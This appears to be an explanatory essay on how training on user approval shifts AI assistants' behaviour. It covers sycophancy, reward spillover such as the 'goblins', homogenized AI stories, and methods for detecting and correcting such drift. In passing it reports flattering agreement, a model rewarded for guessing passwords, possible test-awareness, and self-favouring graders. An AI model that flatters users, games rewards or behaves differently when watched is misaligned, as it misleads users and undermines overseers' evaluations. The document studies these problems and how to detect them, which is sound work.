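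Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though a few were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch.

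The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, which measure much the same thing as the new reward signal. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-ups by agreeing with people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will make it look better. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good.

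This is the clearest public case of user approval helping to change a deployed assistant, and the change was toward agreement, as the redirection hypothesis predicts. It is uncertain how much of the change the thumbs signal caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained on everything except that signal. Memory may have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. The company also gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. The episode provides little evidence about threats or gossip, since agreeing with users can alarm them as well as calm them.

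### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT‑5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed by the increases.

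Goblins appeared more often in GPT‑5.4's responses, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, but the part OpenAI has published doesn't mention creatures.

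OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with the words higher. This is a good real-world example of a reward for one trait unintentionally encouraging another.

The habit spread beyond Nerdy in two ways. During training, goblins also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI also reuses answers from its models as examples for later training. When it searched the example answers for GPT‑5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

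OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT‑5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to keep them out.

The goblins show that a reward used in a small part of a product can spread a motif to the rest of it and to later releases. They aren't evidence that users or raters like goblins, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward or whether human ratings played any part in it. A preference for stories with danger or comforting endings could spread the same way. Because a hopeful last sentence is much less conspicuous than a goblin, people would probably take longer to notice.

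The reward more likely favoured a certain kind of joke than creatures that break expectations, such as goblins and the ghosts that people retell so well, because it also favoured raccoons and pigeons, which are ordinary animals. The 175% figure is an imperfect measure of drift because it comes from everyday conversations, and users may have been asking different questions or choosing different personalities after the launch. OpenAI's measurements during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, are better evidence that the model itself had changed.

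### The same story over and over

When an assistant summarizes the story about the wells, the facts limit what it can write. It has much more freedom when it writes fiction, so any leanings should be easier to see there.

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 stories. They asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on. The plot was mostly the same whatever the setting. A protagonist lives in a small town or returns to one, finds that the community is fading or under threat, and saves it by reviving its traditions, often with a festival. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines". By contrast, Askeladden, the hero of the best-known Norwegian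 folktales, leaves his family, tricks his opponents, wins half a kingdom and never thinks of going back.

Rettberg and Wigers wonder whether their prompt caused some of the similarity. It may well have, since asking for a national story encourages themes of heritage and tradition. But models also write similar stories in response to other prompts. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 endings was like that. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in 16 there is a bakery on the way.

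Xu and colleagues also devised a score for how unusual each event in a story is. They cut the story off at various points before the event, had a model write 20 new continuations from each cut, and counted how many contained a similar event. The event's score for each cut is −ln(p), where p is the share of continuations that contain a similar event, and the final score is an average that gives earlier cuts more weight. An event that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.69, and one that appears in only one of the 20 scores 3.0. Across 100 prompts, stories by people scored much higher than stories by GPT-4 or Llama 3. The two models also shared plots, since Llama's stories scored only slightly higher when GPT-4 wrote the continuations than when Llama did.

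The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap is partly arbitrary. In the published example, the most unusual events score 13.82, the formula's score for a probability of one in a million. Xu and colleagues apparently assigned that score to any event that appeared in none of the continuations. But twenty samples can't distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred, which would score only 4.6.

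The similarity extends to many more models and kinds of request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times, using the kinds of questions real users ask. They measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

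Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of such answers, 20% to 32% already exceeded a similarity score of 0.8. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect survives. They also found a river in 80.5% of time metaphors from 15 newer models, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which suggests that the models use the river by default but can produce other metaphors.

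Neither team collected answers from people. If most people also compared time to a river, the metaphor would be an inherited cliché, and there would be no need to look for its cause in approval training.

### Threatening or reassuring?

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compare human and AI stories in *StoryScope*. They had a model infer a writing prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini then answered 304 questions about the plot, characters and style of every story. Its answers agreed well with human checks on a small sample.

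| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The story ends in understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

These stories are tidy and reassuring, but they contain plenty of dark or scandalous material. GPT-5.4 used gossip or rumour to move the plot along in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other models and the human authors. Gemini's settings were the bleakest, with 88% tagged as bleak and oppressive, yet it also wrote the tidiest endings. Some of the darkness must have come from the human stories behind the prompts, but that can't explain the differences between the models, which all received the same prompts.

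A typical AI plot seems to introduce a threat and then remove it. The small towns in the stories Rettberg and Wigers collected face droughts, developers and decline before a festival saves them. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, and after years of protest, a peace agreement lets them go home. A few stories end less happily. In another Palestinian story, the soldiers come back during a celebration and the struggle goes on.

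These stories would therefore look quite like the ones people pass on if we counted threatening events, but comforting if we measured how they end. Similarly, in the Gemini retelling chains, the risks survived retelling while the tone became more hopeful.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension more directly, by generating 100 possible endings at every sentence of a story and checking how unpredictable they are. It reports that stories by top models had the lowest tension of any group tested, even when AI judges working from written criteria rated them above professional fiction. Using such judges as a source of reward would therefore do little to encourage suspense. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) compared science fiction by people and models, and found that the models wrote more positive relationships between characters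 and less drama.

Human stories often have happy endings too, including Cinderella and most romance films. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American channel known for sentimental romances. In 40% of them, the protagonist returns to the small town where she grew up. The human writers in *StoryScope* had all been published in books, and editors of short fiction may favour ambiguity more than most readers do. The models' endings might not look unusually comforting compared with those of popular films.

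### Before and after post-training

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the base version of OLMo 32B with versions from after each of three further training stages: training on example answers, training on preferred and rejected answers with DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. Each version continued the openings of human stories, and software labelled the main emotion of every sentence.

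The table gives approximate figures for continuations of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the finished model wrote less than half as much. This fits a combination of inheritance and redirection, in which a model picks up a strong tendency toward conflict from its training text and then loses it in post-training. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are overrepresented on the web. Conflict is not the same as danger, though, and warmth and sadness both stayed fairly stable after the first stage, so this is better evidence that the stories became more neutral than that they became more reassuring.

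The gap also depends on which human stories the model is compared with. In the *New Yorker* stories, conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for 41% of sentences, and the finished model fell about 21 percentage points short. In stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, the share was only 23%, and the model fell about 6 points short.

Li and colleagues compared only the base model and the finished assistant in three other model families. With the *New Yorker* openings, the combined share fell from between 55% and 68% to between 33% and 39%. All three assistants wrote calmer stories than their base models, but their shares were only slightly below the human authors'. OLMo's much larger drop may be specific to how its developers trained it.

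It is harder to say which stage is responsible. Training on example answers did most to make different stories alike in style. By one measure, variation between stories fell from six times the human level to 0.84 times after that training, and then to 0.49 times after DPO. But when the model continued the same opening five times, variation between the continuations fell only to 83% of the base model's level after training on example answers. It then fell to around 40% after the two later stages, with almost all of this second drop coming at DPO. This is expected if the choices in the preference data favoured typical text, as human raters seem to.

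This still does not show that human approval flattened the stories. Developers often have other models choose the preferred answers, and Li and colleagues did not examine who or what made the choices for OLMo. The first stage is also hard to interpret because the base model received only the opening of a story, while the later versions got it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. Li and colleagues say their results show where the finished model ended up but don't identify the cause.

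### Elias and the lighthouse

Because OLMo's training data are public, researchers can also look for the source of a particular motif. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, using five simple prompts such as "Tell me a story". The models were a smaller OLMo model and small recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and someone called Elias in 26.5%. The other words included the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker, baker and librarian.

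The name Elias appears about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of recent English novels. Simple inheritance from the training data can't explain this, because the name is also rare in the web text that OLMo learned from. The 11 words are more common in the data for OLMo's later training stages, but even there, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of them.

| Stage of OLMo's post-training | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
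|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The rise from one stage to the next could mean that preferences helped make lighthouses more common, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair of preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, comparing the two wouldn't train the model to write more of them. It would be easy to count the words in both, and to give the same five prompts to OLMo's earlier versions to see when Elias first appears, but their paper doesn't report either test.

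The name Elara is almost absent from the novels but appears 108 times per million words in the stories used to train OLMo after its initial training. Few human authors use the name, so many of those stories probably came from other models. If so, the lighthouse may have spread as the goblins did, through model-written answers that developers reused. This could also help explain why competing companies' models write such similar stories.

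Many stories in the post-training data contain copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest that if developers train a model to avoid all of these, a quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper may be among the safest options left. The company's rules would then explain such stories, even if raters had no particular liking for them.

A reward model could also favour one story even when raters don't. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers, and found that reward models agreed less with human ratings when people rated answers about equally. They argue that training then pushes an assistant toward one answer when people would have been just as happy with another. Some loss of agreement is to be expected, because a correlation usually shrinks when one quantity, in this case the human ratings, hardly varies.

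### Conversations between copies of Claude

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of its Claude Opus 4 model, left to talk to each other, repeatedly ended up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to messages that were mostly symbols.

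One proposed explanation is that each copy matches the other's positive tone and slightly intensifies it. If every reply were 5% warmer than the last, the conversation would be more than four times as warm after 30 replies. Approval training might have supplied the initial warmth, since people seem to like it. But according to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two Chinese models reach the same state within the first half of a conversation, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly don't. Companies train all of these models to be agreeable assistants, so this training can't be the whole explanation.

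The set-up also matters. When Ko and Geiping had copies of a model debate controversial topics for 20 turns, each model's debates ended in their own characteristic style, whatever the topic. In the 2025 study *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, single GPT, Claude and Gemini models prompted to keep attending to their own processing produced similar descriptions of inner experience. Two copies of a model with no task also tend to talk about themselves, which may matter more than any tendency toward warmth. The link to training on user approval remains unproven.

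### What outsiders can't see

An outsider could have noticed the increase by counting mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but finding the cause would have been much harder. Goblins might have become popular on the web, users might have been giving them thumbs-ups, or OpenAI might have changed the system prompt. OpenAI thought a web trend unlikely because it could see that the mentions were concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. To identify the reward responsible, it needed the scores of individual training answers. Someone who studied only GPT‑5.5 would have been examining a model that was never released with the Nerdy personality, which had caused the increase.

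Studies of finished stories have the same difficulty. A plot in which a festival saves a village could come from the base model, the raters' preferences or the example answers. Filtering could matter too. Rettberg and Wigers note that developers remove web pages flagged as violent before training and later teach models to refuse certain subjects. They suspect that these measures, along with the model's averaging of its sources, make the stories bland. Their description of the training is not entirely reliable, however, because it wrongly places gpt-4o-mini in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models.

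Agreement between companies' models doesn't show whether human approval shaped their stories either. The models could resemble each other because raters everywhere have similar tastes, which would be an effect of human approval, but they could also have learned from the same web pages, or developers could have trained them on each other's answers.

Access to the training data helps, but it may not be enough. Hamilton and Mimno could search everything OLMo had learned from, and the counts still didn't explain the lighthouses. The next step would be to retrain the model without the suspected stories and see whether Elias disappears. Few researchers train models specifically to write stories, let alone retrain them to trace a motif's origin. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, found only three papers that used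 post-training alone to generate stories.

The published incidents are also a biased sample, since companies investigate what people notice. Users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and employees kept seeing goblins in model output. A gradual increase in hopeful endings might please users, in which case it would count as an improvement on the usual tests.

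## How training and evaluation could detect the drift

A developer would have to count hopeful endings before training, and keep counting them the same way afterwards, to notice a slow rise. The table lists six measurements in the order a developer would make them. Researchers have tried some form of each, mostly to measure agreement and tone, but nobody seems to have run the whole sequence on one model.

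| Measurement | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training: does the reward favour the trait? | Agreement, some misbehaviours | Threat, bad news, gossip, stereotypes, reassurance |
| 2. During training: trait levels on fixed prompts | Following a user's hint, internal features | The same content traits in a full-size assistant |
| 3. After training: base and tuned models on matched items | Matched items and base models, in separate studies | Both in one study |
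| 4. Retelling chains before and after training | Toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty | Threats and gossip |
| 5. The same text for an AI and for a human reader | One finished model, with other changes to the prompt | A clean comparison before and after approval training |
| 6. One release against the next | Sycophancy, warmth, emotional reliance | Content traits, on a permanent set of prompts |

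### Before training

The first measurement predicts whether training will make each trait more or less common. A developer samples, say, 64 answers from the base policy to each of several hundred prompts. The reward model scores every answer, and classifiers mark whether it contains a threat, bad news, gossip, a stereotype, reassurance or agreement with the user. A trait that tends to appear in higher-scoring answers should become more common.

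The comparison has to stay within each prompt, because an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose 80% of summaries of the wells story mention a danger, but only 10% of summaries of a library opening do. The wells summaries score 1 on average and the library summaries score 3. Within each story, summaries that mention a danger score 0.5 higher than those that don't. The covariance between mentioning a danger and the score then averages +0.06 within the stories, so training should increase mentions of danger. Pooling all the summaries gives −0.29, because the wells summaries mention danger more often but score lower overall. Shapira and colleagues avoided this error by measuring each answer's score relative to the average for its prompt.

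Asking a model to write answers that show a particular trait is useful when the trait is too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. But this can't show how common the trait is, so a developer would want ordinary samples too.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict unintended changes even earlier, from the training data alone. In one test, it predicted that a behaviour would reach a rate of 23.2%, and training then took it to 63.4%. The method got the direction right but badly underestimated the size of the change. For the same task on a smaller model, though, a prediction took only about 7 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 42 minutes for a trial training run.

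### During training

The second measurement is to give every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) the same prompts with the same sampling settings. Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy this way every five updates. They estimated the change with the Price equation from one set of answers and measured it directly from another, so a chance error in one set couldn't make the two results agree. A mismatch would mean there were too few samples or a mistake in the measurement.

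*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes counting a change as a behavioural shift only when it exceeds a threshold chosen for the trait, which is 10 percentage points in the paper's example. Change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for finding where a series changes level, can then identify the checkpoint where the shift happened. With a 10-point threshold, a developer who compared each release only with the last one could miss gradual drift. Six increases of 3 points would take a trait from 30% to 48% without any single increase exceeding the threshold, so the developer also needs to compare each checkpoint with the original model.

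A change in answer length can look like drift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports how often the model reasoned about a grader during reinforcement learning. Longer attempts at a task contained more of this reasoning, and the length of the attempts changed during training. Anthropic therefore separated long attempts from short ones and found that the rate stayed fairly constant within each group. Longer summaries similarly have more room for both dangers and reassurance. Scoring only the first sentence, or counting mentions per hundred words, would reduce the problem.

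### After training

A fair comparison of base and tuned models needs source texts that pair each item of interest with a close match. A text might include one sentence of bad news and one of good news, equal in length, importance and surprise, with the order reversed in half of the texts. Stereotypes can be matched almost exactly by writing two versions of a story, one in which the wife cooks and the husband invites his boss, and one in which they trade roles.

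Suppose the base model keeps 62% of the bad items and 55% of the good ones, while the tuned model keeps 48% and 47%. The tuned model reports less bad news, but mostly because it writes shorter summaries. The drop in bad news's lead over good news, from 7 points to 1, is more informative. Both models should get the same few example summaries. A third model, trained without the approval reward, would show whether approval caused the change.

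Retelling chains are useful when the difference between models in a single answer is small. In a hypothetical example, 30% of texts are alarming at the start. At each retelling, the base model removes the danger from 20% of alarming texts and the tuned model from 15%, while both add a danger to 5% of calm texts. After one retelling, the alarming shares are 27.5% for the base model and 29% for the tuned model, and detecting that difference would take about 14,100 answers from each. After five retellings, the shares are 22.4% and 26.6%, and detecting the difference would take about 1,600 chains, or 8,000 answers, from each model. Estimates of each attractor's position and strength would then show whether the two models' retellings are moving toward different endpoints.

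The fifth measurement gives both models the same text with only the stated reader changed, which the Gemini experiment didn't do.

### Comparing releases, and what laboratories test now

The last measurement compares releases on the same prompts, with no memory or user profile. Laboratories already make similar comparisons for some traits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched that October. It includes new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, in which language models check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's rules. Because these tests count violations, they could miss an assistant becoming much warmer on average without breaking a rule.

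Anthropic describes a broader audit in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. An investigator model sets up scenarios, plays the user and tries to bring out unusual behaviour. It works from about 1,450 scenario descriptions and uses each one twice. A separate judge model then scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions. Several of them are close to the traits in question:

- sycophancy, meaning unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas
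- warmth
- important omissions, meaning failure to mention facts the user would clearly find important
- character drift, the loss of good traits during very long conversations
- "wet blanket", a discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone

The omissions score should detect a summary that leaves out the solvent, but it wouldn't show whether the model omits bad news more often than good news. Sonnet 5's audit has no score for gossip or comforting endings. Anthropic's September card includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. It doesn't test which details the model keeps in a summary.

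Anthropic warns that the audit's scores mean little in absolute terms, because every transcript counts toward nearly every score, even when its subject has nothing to do with the trait being scored. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and changing the investigator can prevent even that. Anthropic changed it before testing Sonnet 5, so it could not compare the results with its earlier ones for Mythos 5, which was not available for retesting. A month later, Anthropic could compare the models again, and it reported that Claude Opus 5 had surpassed both on a variety of the audit's measures.

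Keeping an archive of old answers would make it easier to compare results from a simple summary test after the judge changes, since the new judge could score old and new answers together. An archive wouldn't make interactive audits comparable, because a new investigator asks different questions.

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Sonnet 5's output raised that possibility in about 6% of the audit's transcripts, mostly in extreme scenarios. This is probably a smaller problem for content traits than for dangerous behaviour, because a request to summarize a local news story looks like ordinary use. More generally, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

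### How many answers it takes

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise from 30% to 33% in summaries that open with a danger. The usual formula for the number of answers needed at each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 0.30 and 0.33, this gives 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 independent answers per checkpoint.

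Ten answers to each of 376 prompts also make 3,760, but they aren't independent. Some stories nearly always produce an alarming summary and others almost never do. If the correlation between two answers to the same prompt is ρ, and each prompt gets m answers, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the developer needs about 13,900 answers. Sampling more answers per prompt only helps up to a point, because the developer needs at least about 1,130 prompts however many answers each one gets.

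That calculation assumes different prompts at each checkpoint. Using the same ones allows the developer to compare each story with itself, which removes much of the variation between stories. If the underlying rates for individual prompts have a correlation of r between the two checkpoints, the factor becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρr

At r = 0.9 this is exactly 1, so the original 376 prompts with ten answers each are enough. This is the best statistical argument for fixed prompts. If the effect of training varies widely between stories, r will be lower and fixed prompts will reduce the required sample size by less.

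Reflection handles the same problem by resampling whole tasks when it estimates uncertainty, which keeps repeated attempts together and the two models' results paired. It notes that these intervals don't account for differences between training runs. A second run with the same data and a different random seed might also move a trait by 3 points. To show that approval caused a change, a developer would therefore need several runs with the approval signal and several without it, however many answers they sample from each.

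Other parts of the plan need more answers. Testing six traits at the 5% level gives about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Correcting for this with a stricter level raises the requirement from 3,760 answers to about 5,800. The test with two stated readers compares one difference with another, so it needs about 7,500 answers in each of four groups to detect a 3-point effect. Rare traits need the most answers. If gossip appears in 1% of summaries, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 163,000 answers per checkpoint. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own audit, where some behaviours are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of investigations.

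### Who scores the answers

Nobody can read that many answers, so language models would have to do most of the scoring, and they may share the biases of the models they score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Hiding the author and using graders from several companies should help with favouritism, but it helps less with a bias that all the graders share. If approval training has made every assistant's answers somewhat hopeful, the graders may all rate a hopeful summary as neutral.

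A classifier's errors do limited harm if their rates stay constant between releases. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of alarming summaries and wrongly flags 5% of calm ones. A real rise from 30% to 33% would then appear as 30.5% to 33.1%, and detecting it would take about 5,200 answers. But suppose the new release describes dangers in flatter language, and the classifier catches only 80% of its alarming summaries. The measured rate would fall to 29.8%, and the developer would conclude that the assistant had become less alarming when it had become more alarming. This mistake is quite likely, because the retelling experiments suggest that models can keep the risks in a text while dropping the emotion.

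People therefore need to label a sample from each release, not only the first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against expert labels on 99 held-out examples and found 92.9% agreement. They also repeated their analysis of preference data with two other graders. For the classifier above, about 460 labelled summaries would include roughly 140 alarming ones, enough to measure the 90% figure to within about 5 points. An error of that size could shift the measured rate by more than 1.5 points, so detecting a 3-point drift would require more than 460 labels.

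### Changing prompts and unlisted traits

Live conversations show what users experience, but the mix of topics changes. If 60% of answers about health mention a danger and 5% of other answers do, doubling the share of health questions from 10% to 20% raises the overall rate from 10.5% to 16%, with no change in the model. Fixed prompts avoid this problem, but they slowly go out of date and can leak into training data. A developer could also run both the old and the new model on a fresh sample of recent prompts at each evaluation.

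A list of traits written in 2024 would not have included goblins, but automated searches can find some of what such a list misses. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, a tool that looks for prompts on which a model misbehaves. It starts from a description of a failure, such as unwarranted rebuttals, and repeatedly focuses its search on the combinations of prompt attributes that produce it. SURF needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders could use it on released assistants. But someone has to describe the failure first. If someone suspected that an assistant was sometimes too comforting, SURF could probably find where that happens.

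Soubki and colleagues ranked a model's internal features by their correlation with reward, without needing a description of what to look for. They selected features on one set of answers and confirmed them on another. The confirmation matters because a search through 32,768 features at the 5% significance level would turn up about 1,600 by chance. They also kept only features active in at least 10% of samples. That rule was sensible for their experiment, but it would have excluded rarely active features, such as one for goblins.

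A developer could also adapt the method that Movva and colleagues used to compare preferred and rejected answers in preference data. Software would describe how a new release's answers differ from the old one's on the same prompts, and the developer could then check whether the reward explains any of the differences.

The model might also report changes in its own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to explain their behaviour while they undergo other training, and finds that the explanations can track the behaviour as it changes. The tests covered refusals and the influence of hints on exam questions. It is an open question whether a model could report a growing preference for happy endings, and an assistant trained on approval might describe itself too favourably.

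### A grim story should have a grim summary

Drift can be an improvement. A lower average level of threat isn't good in itself, because a faithful summary of grim news will be grim. The base model isn't a natural standard either, since OLMo's base model wrote far more conflict than human authors did.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with the same problem by labelling users' claims as true or false before judging whether the assistant agreed with them. They then counted agreeing with a false claim as one kind of error and strongly challenging a true one as another.

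A test of summaries could treat danger in the same way. Before seeing any model's output, several people would mark which facts in the source a good summary must include and how certain each one is. Graders would count dangers that a summary omits or plays down separately from those it invents or exaggerates. Suppose 40 of 100 articles are truly alarming. One assistant writes alarming summaries of exactly those 40, while another writes them for 30 of the alarming articles and 10 calm ones. Both assistants write alarming summaries 40% of the time, but the second misleads readers about 20 articles.

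People will disagree about what to include in some summaries. In the contaminated wells story, the solvent and the clean tap water clearly belong, but an editor's decision to include the brother-in-law depends on how much weight they give to a possible conflict of interest. Several reference summaries would show the range of reasonable choices better than one.

### Correcting the reward

If an unwanted trait is growing, the most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. For a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, they consider every distribution of answers that agrees no more often than the base policy does. From these they choose the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one, and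 that a developer can reach it by subtracting the following penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

λ(x) = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here β is again the pressure toward high scores, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If the penalty is zero, training wouldn't have increased agreement on that prompt even without a penalty.

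Suppose every answer that agrees with a false rumour about the water scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The average scores differ by 0.85, but at a pressure of 1 the penalty is only 0.33, because the few excellent corrections already offset part of training's push toward agreement. At a pressure of 3, they offset all of it and the penalty is zero. Subtracting the full 0.85 would push agreement below its original level. Every agreeing answer to a prompt loses the same amount, so training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones among both agreeing answers and corrections.

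Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not work for new prompts. The paper therefore proposes a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps agreement with those beliefs steady only on average, so agreement could rise on some prompts and fall on others. Either penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the base policy already had.

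Both versions also depend on software that detects agreement, and a model in training may learn to agree in ways the software misses, such as by emphasizing only the facts that support a belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their own smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of training.

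Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for any unwanted trait, which changes the reward to r(x, a) − λ · s(x, a), but they don't test it either. Reflection used something like it when Beam began asking needless questions. It added one grader that penalized unnecessary content and another that penalized withheld content, such as when the model asked for clarification instead of answering. Without the second grader, the model might have learned to say too little. Reflection weighted each flag by how often human labels confirmed it, and the needless questions became less common.

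Penalizing one trait can still change another. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but more likely to dampen users' enthusiasm, and Anthropic suspects the two changes are connected. Early users inside the company also found it less warm in personal conversations. For news, penalizing every mention of danger would be worse than the problem, because it would reward an assistant for leaving out the solvent. The penalty would have to apply only to dangers that the source doesn't support.

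### Changing the data or the timing of feedback

Developers can also change the examples and comparisons a model learns from. Removing bad material is simple but can mean losing much of the training material. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use tasks had rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and that the habit carried over to other tasks. A wider check found that about half of these training environments rewarded such tricks or left room for them, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew that half from future training. Filters can also miss the cause. In *From Data to Behavior*, searches of the training data by keyword and by meaning predicted no risk from data that later changed the model's behaviour.

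Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting preference data rather than removing it. A developer could balance a 59 to 41 preference for agreement by counting each comparison that the more agreeable answer won as about 0.7 of a comparison. But applying that weight everywhere would also discount cases in which the user was right. They propose setting separate weights for different kinds of claim, which requires someone to judge the claims first.

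Immediate feedback can also miss problems that users notice only later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Asking users about an answer the next day, or a week later, would give them time to discover that the assistant had left something out.

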